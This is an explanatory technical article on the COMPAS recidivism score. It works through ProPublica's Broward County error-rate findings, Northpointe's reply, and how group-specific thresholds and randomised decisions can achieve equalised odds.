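# Closing the error-rate gap in COMPAS recidivism scores with group-specific thresholds and randomised decisions

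## What ProPublica found in the COMPAS scores, and what equalised odds asks for

COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, is commercial software that estimates how likely a person in the criminal justice system is to offend again. Courts, prisons and parole agencies in several American states use it. The software gives each person a score from 1 (lowest risk) to 10 (highest), which officials consider alongside other information when deciding matters such as pretrial release, supervision and treatment.

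COMPAS became a standard example in debates about algorithmic fairness after the American nonprofit newsroom ProPublica published its investigation *Machine Bias* in May 2016. The investigation found that the score wrongly marked black defendants as likely reoffenders almost twice as often as white defendants. Among people who did reoffend, it missed white defendants more often. One way to shrink such gaps without changing the score is to set a separate cut-off for each racial group and decide some of the cases near it at random. This procedure aims for equalised odds, a condition under which each kind of error is equally common in every group. Whether that is the right condition has been disputed since the maker of COMPAS responded to ProPublica in 2016.

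### COMPAS and the decisions it informs

Tim Brennan, then a professor of statistics, and Dave Wells, who ran a corrections programme in Michigan, founded Northpointe in 1989 and later developed COMPAS. They sold the company to Constellation Software, a Toronto conglomerate, in 2011, and it now does business as equivant. Northpointe's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012) describes the product as a risk and needs assessment. Besides predicting new offences, COMPAS measures problems such as substance abuse or unstable housing, so that staff can plan treatment. Its two main risk scales are for recidivism of any kind and for violent recidivism. The dispute has mostly been about the first.

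The full questionnaire has 137 items, which defendants answer themselves or staff fill in from criminal records. The items include whether a parent ever went to jail and how many of the person's friends take illegal drugs, but none is about race. The company does not publish its formula, although it told ProPublica that the formula uses education and employment. equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, a reply to a critical journal article of January 2018, says that most of the 137 items measure needs and are not used in the risk score.

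A COMPAS score ranks a person's raw result against those of a reference population, or norm group, by showing which tenth of that group the person falls into. The *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* explains that someone with a 4 looks less risky than 60 percent of the norm group and more risky than 30 percent. Each agency picks its own norm group from options such as prison, jail or probation populations, so the same answers could produce a different score elsewhere. The guide treats scores of 1 to 4 as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. A score is not a probability of rearrest, so researchers have to follow people with a given score to find out how often they reoffend.

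Officials use the score differently from place to place. The sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida, adopted COMPAS in 2008 to relieve a crowded jail by helping to identify people whom judges could safely release on bail before trial. Judges there see the score but don't have to follow it. John Hurley, who oversaw most of the county's pretrial release hearings, told ProPublica he had not relied on it for a couple of years. In Wisconsin, judges have seen the score at sentencing. One of them, James Babler, threw out a plea deal for a year in county jail after seeing a defendant's scores and imposed two years in state prison. He later cut the sentence to 18 months and said he would probably have given that without COMPAS. Brennan, a defence witness in the appeal, testified that he had not designed the software for sentencing.

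COMPAS is still in use ten years after the ProPublica investigation. The Wisconsin Department of Corrections' *Becky Young Recidivism Reduction Annual Report Fiscal Year 2025* counts 29,181 COMPAS assessments in the year to June 2025. The risk level guides how closely agents supervise a person in the community, which programmes a prisoner enters first, and how agents respond to violations. In California, the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026) lists COMPAS as one of six high-risk systems that state agencies run. LAist's *California admits using high-risk AI* reports that the state had declared none the year before, although its prisons had used COMPAS for at least a decade.

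California's prisons use COMPAS mainly to assess needs and draw up rehabilitation plans. Their primary predictor of risk is a different instrument, built only from criminal records. The California Department of Technology says, though, that COMPAS helps parole staff decide whom to watch more closely. New York's parole board must also consider the scores. According to a court ruling published by FindLaw, an administrative appeal overturned a 2022 denial of parole because the board had not explained why it departed from a prisoner's low COMPAS scores. The University of Oxford's *United States of America*, an overview of AI in the country's justice system, lists COMPAS among the tools that courts use before trial and at sentencing.

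Most of these uses differ from the one ProPublica studied. Its figures describe people awaiting trial in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and error rates among Wisconsin probationers or Californian prisoners could be higher or lower. Most of the debate has nevertheless relied on the Broward data, largely because ProPublica made them public.

### How ProPublica built its data

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains the method. The reporters used a public records request to obtain the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County had assessed in 2013 and 2014. They dropped assessments made at parole, probation or other later stages, which left 11,757 people scored before trial. They then downloaded around 80,000 criminal records, running to 1 April 2016, from the county clerk's website and matched them to the scores by name and date of birth. ProPublica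 put the error rate of this matching at 3.75 percent, based on a sample of 400. For race, the reporters used the sheriff's classification.

The reporters counted someone as having reoffended if they were arrested again within two years of the COMPAS assessment. They chose two years because that is the period the score is meant to cover, according to Northpointe's guide. The new offence had to lead to a jail booking and had to come after the crime that prompted the score. Traffic tickets, some breaches of municipal ordinances and arrests for missing a court date did not count. "Reoffended" therefore means rearrested, which is only a stand-in for committing a crime, because some people offend without being arrested and police sometimes arrest people who have done nothing.

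To compare error rates, ProPublica removed everyone for whom it had less than two years of information. That left 7,214 defendants, of whom 3,696 were black, 2,454 were white and 1,064 belonged to other groups.

ProPublica's last step was to turn the ten possible scores into two labels. It counted every score of 5 or more as higher risk, which combined Northpointe's medium and high bands, citing a remark in the company's guide that supervision agencies take more interest in medium and high scores than in low ones. The choice is defensible, but ProPublica created the higher-risk label for its analysis. No Broward judge applied a rule of detaining everyone who scored 5 or above, and the label treats a 5 exactly like a 10. When ProPublica raised the cutoff to 8, the ratio between the groups grew, and black defendants were then three times as likely as white defendants to receive a false high-risk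 rating.

### The counts and the error rates

With the cut at 5, the two groups divide as follows.

| | Not flagged (score 1–4) | Flagged (score 5–10) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, did not reoffend | 990 | 805 | 1,795 |
| Black, reoffended | 532 | 1,369 | 1,901 |
| White, did not reoffend | 1,139 | 349 | 1,488 |
| White, reoffended | 461 | 505 | 966 |

These counts give three rates. The base rate is the share of a group that reoffended. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-reoffenders who were flagged. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of reoffenders who were flagged. One minus the TPR is the false negative rate, the share of reoffenders labelled low risk.

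| | Black defendants | White defendants | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 1,901 / 3,696 = 51.43% | 966 / 2,454 = 39.36% | 12.1 points |
| FPR | 805 / 1,795 = 44.85% | 349 / 1,488 = 23.45% | 21.4 points |
| TPR | 1,369 / 1,901 = 72.01% | 505 / 966 = 52.28% | 19.7 points |

The difference in the FPR row is the finding that made the headlines. If black non-reoffenders had been flagged at the white rate, about 421 of them would have been flagged instead of 805. The TPR row shows the other half of the finding, which ProPublica reported as false negative rates of 28 percent for black defendants and 48 percent for white defendants. If white reoffenders had been flagged at the black rate, about 696 of them would have been flagged instead of 505.

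Black defendants were also less likely to get low scores, which might be explained by factors other than race, such as age or prior arrests. ProPublica tested for this with a logistic regression, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant. After it adjusted for prior crimes, age, gender, the seriousness of the charge and whether the person later reoffended, black defendants were still 45 percent more likely than white defendants to score above the low band. Age had a larger effect than race in the same model. Defendants under 25 were 2.5 times as likely as middle-aged ones to get a higher score. The regression makes it harder to attribute the whole gap to criminal history, though it adjusts only for the factors in the model, and the questionnaire covers many others. The violent recidivism scale showed a similar pattern of errors, with an FPR of 38 percent for black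 defendants and 18 percent for white defendants.

ProPublica wrote that COMPAS correctly predicted recidivism 61 percent of the time. This is the share of flagged people who went on to reoffend (2,035 of 3,317, all groups included), not the share of all defendants it labelled correctly. The latter, which also counts unflagged people who did not reoffend, is 65 percent (4,716 of 7,214). By either measure, the score has some predictive value but makes many errors.

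### Northpointe's reply

equivant's *Response to ProPublica* rejects the charge of racial bias outright, on the strength of the company's own analysis of ProPublica's data. The company's case rests on two other comparisons. The first begins with the people who carry a flag and asks how many of them reoffended. Among flagged black defendants the figure was 63 percent (1,369 of 2,174) and among flagged white defendants 59 percent (505 of 854), which comes close to what statisticians call predictive parity: a flag goes with about the same rate of reoffending in both groups. The second comparison concerns how well the score ranks people by risk. By ProPublica's own estimate, the score put a randomly chosen pair of defendants in the right order 62.5 percent of the time for white defendants and 62.3 percent for black defendants. In Northpointe's view a score with these properties treats the groups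 alike. The percentages on the two sides do not contradict each other, since both sets come from the same eight counts with different denominators, and an imperfect score cannot in general satisfy both standards when base rates differ. The disagreement is about which denominator matters.

### Equalised odds

The standard behind ProPublica's comparison received a precise form in the same year, when Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed equalised odds as a test for discrimination in any system that predicts an outcome. Let A stand for a person's group and Y for what really happened, with Y = 1 for someone who reoffended and Y = 0 for someone who did not. Let Ŷ stand for the decision, with Ŷ = 1 for a flag. A rule satisfies equalised odds if Ŷ is independent of A conditional on Y. For two groups and a yes-or-no flag, that comes down to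 two equations:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = black, Y = 0) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = white, Y = 0)

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = black, Y = 1) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = white, Y = 1)

The first line requires equal FPRs and the second equal TPRs. Together they mean that once we know whether a person reoffended, learning their race should tell us nothing more about whether the rule flagged them. We can measure how far a rule falls short by its equalised odds gap, the larger of the differences in FPR and TPR between groups. For COMPAS with the cut at 5, the gap is 21.4 percentage points.

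The table of counts above is enough to check the condition. Hardt and colleagues call such a test "oblivious" because it uses only the decision, the group and the outcome, not the questionnaire or the formula. This makes it practical for a product whose formula is secret. However, they acknowledge that the test cannot distinguish between two systems that produce identical counts for very different reasons. It also cannot detect a problem with the outcome itself. If police arrest one group more readily than another for the same conduct, a rule may satisfy equalised odds for rearrest but not for reoffending.

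A rule can also satisfy equalised odds without being useful. Flagging everybody satisfies it, with both rates at 100 percent in every group. Flagging nobody or giving every defendant the same chance of a flag by lottery also satisfies it. The paper therefore treats equalised odds as a constraint and looks for the rule with the lowest loss from errors among those that meet it.

Equalised odds differs from demographic parity, a simpler criterion that requires a rule to flag the same share of each group. COMPAS fails that criterion too, since the cut at 5 flags 58.8 percent of black and 34.8 percent of white defendants. But meeting one criterion does not guarantee meeting the other. A rule with an FPR of 30 percent and a TPR of 60 percent in both groups would meet equalised odds. It would still flag 45.4 percent of black and 41.8 percent of white defendants in the Broward data, because a larger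 share of the black defendants reoffended. A perfect predictor would flag 51.4 percent of black and 39.4 percent of white defendants, which are the two groups' base rates of reoffending.

Hardt and colleagues raise this last case as an objection to demographic parity, which would forbid a perfect prediction whenever base rates differ. They add that a rule could satisfy demographic parity while picking out reoffenders accurately in one group and choosing people at random in the other, as long as it selected the same share of each. Someone who thinks the base rates reflect unequal policing may be less persuaded by the first objection, since a "perfect" prediction of arrests would reproduce that inequality.

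The same paper proposes a weaker condition, equal opportunity, which keeps only the second equation, so TPRs must be equal but FPRs can differ. The paper introduces it for cases where Y = 1 is a good outcome, such as repaying a loan, and the decision grants something people want. Equal opportunity then means that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan whatever their group. In COMPAS, however, Y = 1 means a new arrest, and the decision is one people would rather avoid. Equal TPRs make the flag equally likely to catch reoffenders of either race, but they don't protect the 805 black defendants who were flagged and did not reoffend. Protecting them by the logic of the loan example would mean treating staying free of arrest as the good outcome and a low-risk label as the benefit, which would require equal FPRs instead. Equalised odds avoids this choice because it requires both equal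 TPRs and equal FPRs.

In the Broward data, the cut at 5 gives black defendants both the higher FPR and the higher TPR, so it flags them more often whether or not they go on to reoffend. This is roughly the pattern one would see if a single score had a lower threshold for one group than for the other, so the threshold is the obvious thing to change first.

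## First step: a separate threshold for each group

A threshold determines both the FPR and the TPR. Lowering it flags more people who would reoffend, but also more who would not, and raising it does the reverse. Before choosing a new threshold for either group, we need to know which pairs of rates are possible for that group.

### Building an ROC curve from the decile scores

Statisticians plot these pairs on a receiver operating characteristic curve, or ROC curve, with the FPR on the horizontal axis and the TPR on the vertical axis. To draw one for COMPAS, take a single group and start with a cut so high that no score reaches it. The rule then flags nobody, and both rates are zero. Now lower the cut to 10, then to 9, and so on. Each step adds one more decile of people to those already flagged. The FPR rises by the share of the group's non-reoffenders who have that score, and the TPR rises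 by the share of its reoffenders who have it. At a cut of 1 the rule flags everybody and both rates reach 100 percent. In symbols, with R for the decile score and t for the cut, the curve for group a consists of the points

C_a(t) = ( Pr(R ≥ t | A = a, Y = 0), Pr(R ≥ t | A = a, Y = 1) ).

In the Broward data, 285 white defendants had a score of 4, of whom 172 did not reoffend and 113 did. Lowering the threshold for white defendants from 5 to 4 therefore flags another 172 of the 1,488 white non-reoffenders, which moves the point 11.6 percentage points to the right. It also flags another 113 of the 966 white reoffenders, which moves the point up by 11.7 percentage points.

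A lottery would produce the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right, since it flags reoffenders and non-reoffenders at the same rate. A useful score gives a curve that lies above the diagonal, and a perfect score's curve would pass through the top left corner, where the rule flags every reoffender and nobody else.

Northpointe's technical reply to ProPublica lists both rates at every decile cut, for white and for black defendants. These are the rows around the middle of the scale, with the extra decimal place that ProPublica's data allow, in order of FPR:

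| Group and cut | FPR | TPR |
|---|---|---|
| Black, 5 or more | 44.8% | 72.0% |
| White, 4 or more | 35.0% | 64.0% |
| Black, 6 or more | 34.3% | 62.8% |
| Black, 7 or more | 24.9% | 51.4% |
| White, 5 or more | 23.5% | 52.3% |

ProPublica's comparison used the top and bottom rows. The second and third rows are almost the same, and so are the last two.

### Moving the two cuts

If the county raises the threshold for black defendants from 5 to 6 and lowers it for white defendants from 5 to 4, the difference in FPR falls from 21.4 points to 0.7, and the difference in TPR falls from 19.7 points to 1.2. The equalised odds gap is then 1.2 points. Both rates are now slightly higher for white defendants, whereas before they were higher for black defendants.

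The new thresholds change the labels of about 650 people, a little over a tenth of the 6,150 black and white defendants. Roughly 365 black defendants with a score of 5 lose their flag, and the 285 white defendants with a score of 4 gain one. The gap closes partly because the number of black defendants flagged among those who did not reoffend falls from 805 to about 615, and partly because the same number for white defendants rises from 349 to 521. The share of correct labels drops by less than a percentage point. Everyone with a score of 3 or less, or 6 or more, keeps the same label, but at scores of 4 and 5 race now determines the label, because the rule flags white defendants and not black defendants.

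*Algorithmic Fairness*, a chapter of the textbook *Elements of Data Science*, reworks ProPublica's data and reaches nearly the same cuts by a different method. It takes the error rates for all 7,214 defendants as the target (an FPR of 32.3 percent and a false negative rate of 37.4 percent) and looks for the threshold at which each group would match them. With a rule that flags anyone whose score is above the threshold, this gives about 3.2 for white defendants and 5.1 for black defendants. Scores are whole numbers, so in practice the rule flags white defendants who score 4 or higher and black defendants who score 6 or higher. The fractions come from drawing straight lines between neighbouring points on the curves. Even with fractions, no single threshold matches both target rates exactly for either group. For white defendants the FPR reaches its target at 3.23 and the false negative rate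 at 3.12, while for black defendants they do so at 5.21 and 5.02.

Other pairs of cuts work besides 4 and 6. Keeping the white cut at 5 and moving the black cut to 7 leaves a gap of 1.4 points, as the last two rows of the table show. No white defendant's label changes, and about 750 black defendants lose their flag. A 2019 interactive article in MIT Technology Review lets readers move the thresholds themselves. Its own solution is stricter, flagging white defendants at 7 or above and black defendants at 9 or above. This brings both FPRs to roughly 9 percent, but about three quarters of reoffenders in each group go unflagged.

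In all three pairs, the cut for black defendants is two deciles above the cut for white defendants. Each pair nearly satisfies equalised odds, so that criterion gives no reason to prefer one. The choice depends on how bad it is to flag someone who would not have reoffended, compared with missing someone who would. MIT Technology Review followed the eighteenth-century English judge William Blackstone, who held that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. A sheriff worried about new offences would probably choose a lower pair. The cuts at 4 and 6 keep the error rates for all defendants combined close to those of the original rule, so they change the balance between the groups without making the system much stricter or more lenient overall.

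### Why two cuts are enough here

Separate thresholds can bring the groups' error rates this close together only because their ROC curves nearly coincide. The area under an ROC curve is the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender, counting ties as half. Random scores would give an area of 0.5 and perfect prediction an area of 1. For the two groups in Broward the areas are 0.692 and 0.693. Elements of Data Science, which fits a smoother curve through the same points, gets 0.695 for black defendants and 0.700 for white ones. ProPublica's figures of about 62 percent measure much the same thing, and are probably lower because its calculation treats ties differently. By all of these measures, COMPAS ranks people with about the same accuracy in both groups.

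In the table, the points on the groups' curves lie close together. Equal areas alone would not establish this, because curves with different shapes can enclose the same area. Hardt and colleagues call a score's ROC curves *identical* if every cut puts all groups at the same point, and *matching* if the groups trace the same line but may reach a given point at different cuts. With identical curves, any single threshold satisfies equalised odds. With matching curves, a single threshold generally fails, but a separate threshold for each group can satisfy equalised odds without randomisation. The COMPAS curves come close to matching but are far from identical. A cut of 5 puts black defendants well up the line and white defendants further down it, and ProPublica's gap is the distance between those two points.

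This is why moving the shared cut doesn't help much, as ProPublica's three-to-one ratio at a cut of 8 illustrates. The ratio is smaller in MIT Technology Review's random sample of 500 defendants, where the FPRs at the same cut are 16 percent for black defendants and 7 percent for white defendants. The gap does shrink from 21 percentage points to 9, but any sufficiently strict cut shrinks it, because fewer people in either group are flagged. A shared cut is certain to close the gap only if it flags everyone or no one.

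For men and women in the same data, a single threshold already gives similar error rates. Elements of Data Science repeated the analysis by sex and found FPRs of 32.4 percent for men and 32.1 percent for women at the usual threshold of 5, with TPRs of 62.9 and 60.8 percent. The two ROC curves are nearly the same, and this time the threshold falls at nearly the same place on both. Yet 47 percent of men reoffended, compared with 36 percent of women, a difference almost as large as the one between black and white defendants. Unequal base rates therefore don't always lead to unequal error rates. Here, they instead mean that a woman is less likely to reoffend than a man with the same score. By contrast, black and white defendants with the same score reoffend at similar rates, and the higher base rate among black defendants pushes their scores up, including the scores of those who did not go on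 to reoffend.

The error rates do not establish that COMPAS adds about two deciles to black defendants' scores and that the separate thresholds remove them, although they are consistent with it. Hardt and colleagues show why with two imaginary scores. One uses a feature that reveals a person's group, such as the language spoken at home, which improves prediction because the groups have different base rates. The other uses only something like wealth, which predicts loan repayment directly but is unevenly spread between the groups. They choose the numbers so that score, group and outcome have the same joint distribution in both cases, which means the same shift in thresholds equalises the error rates in both. The shift undoes something close to profiling in the first case, but in the second it compensates one group for a difference that the score did not create, which the paper calls a form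 of "corrective discrimination". Someone who accepts the adjustment in one case might well reject it in the other.

### When the curves do not meet

*Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds* (Small, Sokol and colleagues, 2023) explains that, for two groups, one threshold per group gives exact equalised odds wherever the groups' ROC curves happen to meet. If they meet only at the corners, thresholds alone can equalise the odds only by flagging everyone or no one, which is useless. Suppose that at an FPR of 30 percent a score catches 70 percent of reoffenders in one group and 60 percent in another, and that the first group's curve stays above the second's everywhere between the corners. Changing the first group's threshold moves it along its own curve, which never touches the other between the corners. Even when the curves do cross, they may do so at a point where the rule misses nearly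 every reoffender or flags nearly everyone.

Hardt and colleagues give a real example using 301,536 TransUnion credit scores from 2003, divided among Asian, white, Hispanic and black borrowers. They counted a person as defaulting if they left any debt unpaid for at least 90 days. The scores predicted repayment better for white borrowers than for the other groups, so the curves lay at different heights and separate thresholds could not produce equalised odds across all four groups.

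Having more groups also makes this harder. Two curves in the same square may well cross somewhere, but a third need not pass through the same point, and Small and colleagues consider a shared intersection highly unlikely with more than two groups. An agency that wanted to equalise errors across both race and sex would need at least four curves to meet at a single point.

### Equalising one error rate or both

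When the curves do not meet, one option is to adopt a weaker condition. Equal opportunity equalises only the TPR, so it needs two points at the same height, one on each curve. Equalising only the FPR needs two points on the same vertical line. If the curves are continuous, such points always exist, however far apart the curves lie, so one threshold per group is enough in either case. The other rate can still differ between the groups. In the invented example above, setting both FPRs at 30 percent leaves a difference of 10 percentage points in the TPR.

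The credit data give an idea of what the stronger condition costs. Hardt and colleagues imagined a lender that makes money on a loan if the chance of default is below 18 percent, and compared the profit under several rules with the highest profit possible. (As in the earlier loan example, a "positive" is a borrower who repays.)

| Rule for granting loans | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One threshold for everybody | 99.3% |
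| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

Equalised odds, which equalises both rates, cost the lender 19.8 percent of its profit, while equal opportunity, which equalises only one, cost 7.2 percent. Equalised odds cost more because it limits every group to the accuracy available for the group that the score predicts worst. Under equal opportunity, the lender can use its better information about white borrowers to turn down more of those who would default. Equalised odds rules this out because white defaulters would then be less likely to get a loan than defaulters from other groups.

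Hardt and colleagues regard this partly as an advantage, because the lender bears the cost of poor prediction and can reduce it by gathering better data, which the badly predicted group cannot do. But in their own results, the lender lends more cautiously under equalised odds, and creditworthy people in all four groups find it slightly harder to get a loan. The incentive to gather better data also looks weaker in a courtroom, where a less accurate flag would harm defendants and potential victims, and would affect the company that sells the score only if its customers complained.

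This choice matters little for black and white defendants in Broward. Their ROC curves nearly coincide, so thresholds that bring the FPRs together also bring the TPRs together, and requiring only one of the two rates to match would gain very little. The choice would matter in a county where COMPAS ranked defendants in one group noticeably more accurately than those in the other.

### The limits of ten scores and fixed cuts

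Even when the two groups' curves match, a coarse score can keep their error rates from matching. Ten deciles allow only nine cuts that flag some people and not others, so each group can reach only nine points on its curve. In the middle of the Broward curves, moving the cut by one decile changes the FPR or TPR by 9 to 12 percentage points. The point for black defendants at a threshold of 6 happened to fall close to the point for white defendants at 4. If one group's points had fallen halfway between the other's, the best pair of cuts could have left a gap of about 5 percentage points, even though the underlying curves were the same.

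Exact equality is out of reach in these data for an even simpler reason. The numbers of black and white non-reoffenders, 1,795 and 1,488, have no common factor greater than 1, so any rule that gives each person a definite label will produce different FPRs unless it flags all of the non-reoffenders or none of them. A finer score would shrink the difference but not remove it. A difference of a hundredth of a percentage point would not matter to anyone designing a county jail's policy, so the width of the decile steps is the more serious problem.

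Coarse scores also make it hard to meet the standard that Northpointe defends. Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, looked for the most accurate rule for the Broward data that satisfies a strict version of predictive parity, in which flagged people reoffend at the same rate in both groups and so do unflagged people. They assumed that a given decile carries the same risk for black and white defendants, which is approximately true. Their best rule flags black defendants from a score of 5. For white defendants no single threshold works, and the nearest is 6. So the most accurate rule under this standard also treats defendants differently by race, but it raises the white threshold from 5, while equalised odds lowers it.

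A threshold is one kind of deterministic rule, which always gives the same decision to people with the same recorded information. A more elaborate rule might use the full questionnaire and pick out unusual combinations of answers. Tang and Zhang (2022), in *Attainability and Optimality*, prove that equalised odds may be unattainable even with this flexibility and unlimited data. Their result applies when the outcome is related to group membership and every combination of group and outcome occurs. A deterministic rule then satisfies equalised odds if and only if it meets two conditions. It must give each possible decision to some people in every group. It must also flag the same share of reoffenders in every group, and the same share of non-reoffenders in every group.

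The second condition is close to a restatement of equalised odds, so the theorem is less surprising than it may sound. The difficulty is that a rule built for accuracy selects people by how likely they are to reoffend, and there is no general reason for the selected sets to match on both shares at once. The theorem covers only exact equality, not how close a deterministic rule can get. In Broward, two whole-number thresholds get within 1.2 points of equality.

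Tang and Zhang also show that, under mild assumptions, a useful rule with exactly equal error rates exists if it may give different decisions to people with the same information. For a score with few values, the smallest departure from fixed thresholds is to keep a separate threshold for each group and decide at random only for people whose score is exactly at it. Canetti, Cohen and colleagues (2019) use this method in their work on predictive values, *From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions*.

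## Second step: deciding some cases by chance to close the remaining gap

The thresholds of 6 and 4 leave a gap of 1.2 percentage points because the threshold for white defendants can move only in whole deciles. Hardt and colleagues reach the points on the curve between deciles by flagging a random subset of the people at the threshold. This method also works when the groups' curves do not meet.

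### Mixing two thresholds

Suppose an agency has two cuts for one group, a lower cut t₀ and a higher cut t₁. For each person it tosses a biased coin that comes up heads with probability p. On heads it applies the lower cut, and on tails the higher one. The coin makes no difference to people who score below t₀, because neither cut flags them, or to people who score t₁ or more, because both cuts do. It matters only for those in between, so the rule is

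Pr(Ỹ = 1 | R, A = a) = 0 if R < t₀

Pr(Ỹ = 1 | R, A = a) = p if t₀ ≤ R < t₁

Pr(Ỹ = 1 | R, A = a) = 1 if R ≥ t₁.

Here R is the score, A is the group, and Ỹ is the new decision, with a tilde to tell it apart from the original flag Ŷ. Each group has its own t₀, t₁ and p. Everyone between the thresholds faces the same probability, so this is fixed randomisation. (Other versions let the probability rise smoothly with the score.)

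The error rates follow directly. The rule flags every non-reoffender at or above t₁ and a share p of those between the cuts, so

FPR = FPR(t₁) + p × [FPR(t₀) − FPR(t₁)].

The same formula holds for the TPR. Both rates move the same fraction p of the way from the higher cut's values to the lower cut's, so the new point lies on the straight line between the two cuts' points. For example, a p of 0.5 gives the midpoint.

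In the decile example, the cut for black defendants stays at 6. White defendants get t₀ = 4 and t₁ = 5, so the rule always flags a score of 5 or more and flags a score of 4 with probability p. Matching the FPR of black defendants requires p ≈ 0.94, and matching their TPR requires p ≈ 0.90. Setting p = 0.92 is a compromise halfway between the two.

| Rule | FPR | TPR |
|---|---|---|
| Black, 6 or more | 34.3% | 62.8% |
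| White, 5 or more | 23.5% | 52.3% |
| White, 4 or more | 35.0% | 64.0% |
| White, 5 or more, plus 92% of those scoring 4 | 34.1% | 63.0% |

Both groups are now at roughly (0.34, 0.63), and the equalised odds gap is below 0.3 points. Of the 285 white defendants with a score of 4, about 262 would get a flag and 23 would not.

These are averages over many draws. In any single run, chance would typically shift the white rates by a quarter to a third of a percentage point in either direction, which is as much as the remaining gap. Tuning p to a third decimal place would therefore achieve nothing in a county of this size.

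### Points below the line

No value of p makes the two groups match exactly, because the point for black defendants lies a little under half a percentage point below the line that white defendants can reach. An exact match requires making the rule for white defendants slightly worse.

An agency can do this by mixing an ordinary threshold with a rule that flags nobody or everybody, which are the two ends of the curve. For example, it could flag white defendants who score 4 or more and then remove 2 percent of those flags at random. Both rates fall by 2 percent, to 34.3 and 62.7 percent, within about a tenth of a percentage point of the rates for black defendants. Like the earlier rule, this one spares about 23 people, but it chooses them from everyone who scored 4 or more, including people who scored 10. The earlier rule randomises only among people at the threshold, which seems easier to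 defend, and the gaps left by the two rules differ too little to matter.

Mixing thresholds in these ways can give a group any point on or under the convex hull of its ROC curve. The convex hull is the smallest shape without dents that contains all the curve's points. Mixing neighbouring corners of the hull gives the points along its edge, and mixing in a decision that ignores the score gives the points inside. Hardt and colleagues write D_a for the part of group a's region that lies on or above the diagonal.

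With a continuous score, two thresholds are always enough to reach any point in the region. A line from the bottom left corner, where nobody is flagged, through the target must meet the curve beyond the target, so the agency can use the cut at that point and remove some flags at random. With only ten scores, the line may meet the hull between two cuts, and the rule then needs both cuts as well as the random removal of flags.

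### Choosing the common point

Each group can reach its own region, so a common point has to lie in all of the regions at once. Their overlap, D, contains many such points, and the best is the one whose errors cost least. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, state the problem in a form that amounts to this:

minimise γ₀ × ℓ(1,0) × π₀ + (1 − γ₁) × ℓ(0,1) × π₁, over all points (γ₀, γ₁) in D.

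- γ₀ is the common FPR and γ₁ is the common TPR.
- ℓ(1,0) is the cost of flagging someone who does not reoffend, and ℓ(0,1) is the cost of failing to flag someone who does. The first number in the brackets is the decision and the second is the outcome. Correct decisions cost nothing.
- π₀ is the share of all defendants who do not reoffend and π₁ is the share who do. For black and white defendants in Broward these are 53.4 and 46.6 percent.

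The first term is the average cost of wrongful flags and the second is the average cost of missed reoffenders. The 2016 paper's version for scores omits π₀ and π₁, so anyone using it has to include these two shares in the costs.

With ten deciles, each region is a polygon, and so is the overlap. Minimising a weighted sum of γ₀ and γ₁ over the overlap is therefore a linear programme, which standard software solves almost instantly. The minimum is always reached at a corner of the overlap (if two corners tie, every point on the edge between them is equally good). Each corner is either a corner of one group's own hull or a point where the edges of two hulls cross.

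The decile example is of the first sort. If both errors have a weight of 1, the formula gives about 0.357 at the point for black defendants with a cut of 6, compared with 0.359 at a cut of 7 and 0.370 at a cut of 5. The point at 6 is a corner of the hull for black defendants and lies just inside the hull for white defendants, so black defendants keep a plain threshold and only white defendants have some cases decided by chance. The difference between cuts of 6 and 7 is small enough that a cut of 7 would be better if a wrongful flag counted even a tenth more than a missed reoffender.

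Cruz and Hardt also give a version that allows a small gap. Each group gets its own point in its own region, and any two groups' FPRs may differ by at most a tolerance r, as may their TPRs. The overall FPR is the average of the groups' FPRs, weighted by each group's share of the non-reoffenders, and the overall TPR is the average of their TPRs, weighted by each group's share of the reoffenders. This is still a linear programme. In Cruz and Hardt's illustration, a tolerance of 5 percentage points removes the need for any randomisation, because each group can move back to a corner of its own hull. In Broward, a tolerance of 1.2 points would permit the plain cuts at 6 and 4, and a county could reasonably accept a gap that small rather than decide cases by chance.

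### When only the label is available

An agency may not have the decile scores. Suppose it receives only a label, flagged or not flagged, with the cut at 5, and knows from past cases how often each label was right in each group. The agency cannot move the thresholds, so it has to close the gap by randomisation alone.

Hardt and colleagues treat this case first. A new rule can depend only on the old label and the group, so four probabilities describe it completely, and these are the variables of the linear programme: the chance that the rule flags a previously flagged black defendant, a previously unflagged black defendant, a previously flagged white defendant, and a previously unflagged white defendant. Each group's region is a quadrilateral with corners at (0, 0), (1, 1), the group's present point, and the point it would reach if the rule swapped every label. The last corner lies below the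 diagonal and is not useful here.

In the Broward data, black defendants start at (0.448, 0.720) and white defendants at (0.235, 0.523). Taking flags away from black defendants at random moves them down a straight line towards (0, 0). Giving flags to unflagged white defendants at random moves them up a straight line towards (1, 1). The common point is where the lines cross. If k is the share of flagged black defendants who keep their flag, and q is the share of unflagged white defendants who gain one, ProPublica's counts give two equations, the first for the FPR and the second for the TPR:

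k × 805 / 1,795 = (349 + 1,139q) / 1,488

k × 1,369 / 1,901 = (505 + 461q) / 966

The solution is k = 0.855 and q = 0.194. The rule removes 14.5 percent of the flags on black defendants and flags 19.4 percent of the unflagged white defendants. Putting these shares back into the counts confirms that the rates agree.

| | Flagged before | Flagged after (average) | New rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, did not reoffend | 805 | 688 | FPR 38.3% |
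| White, did not reoffend | 349 | 570 | FPR 38.3% |
| Black, reoffended | 1,369 | 1,170 | TPR 61.6% |
| White, reoffended | 505 | 595 | TPR 61.6% |

This common point has an FPR about 4 points higher and a TPR about 1 point lower than the one from the decile scores. The two rules change nearly the same number of labels, about 630 each, but for different defendants. The decile rule removes flags from black defendants who scored 5, of whom 48 percent reoffended. The label-only rule draws from all flagged black defendants, of whom 63 percent reoffended. The decile rule adds flags among white defendants of whom 40 percent reoffended, compared with 29 percent for the label-only rule.

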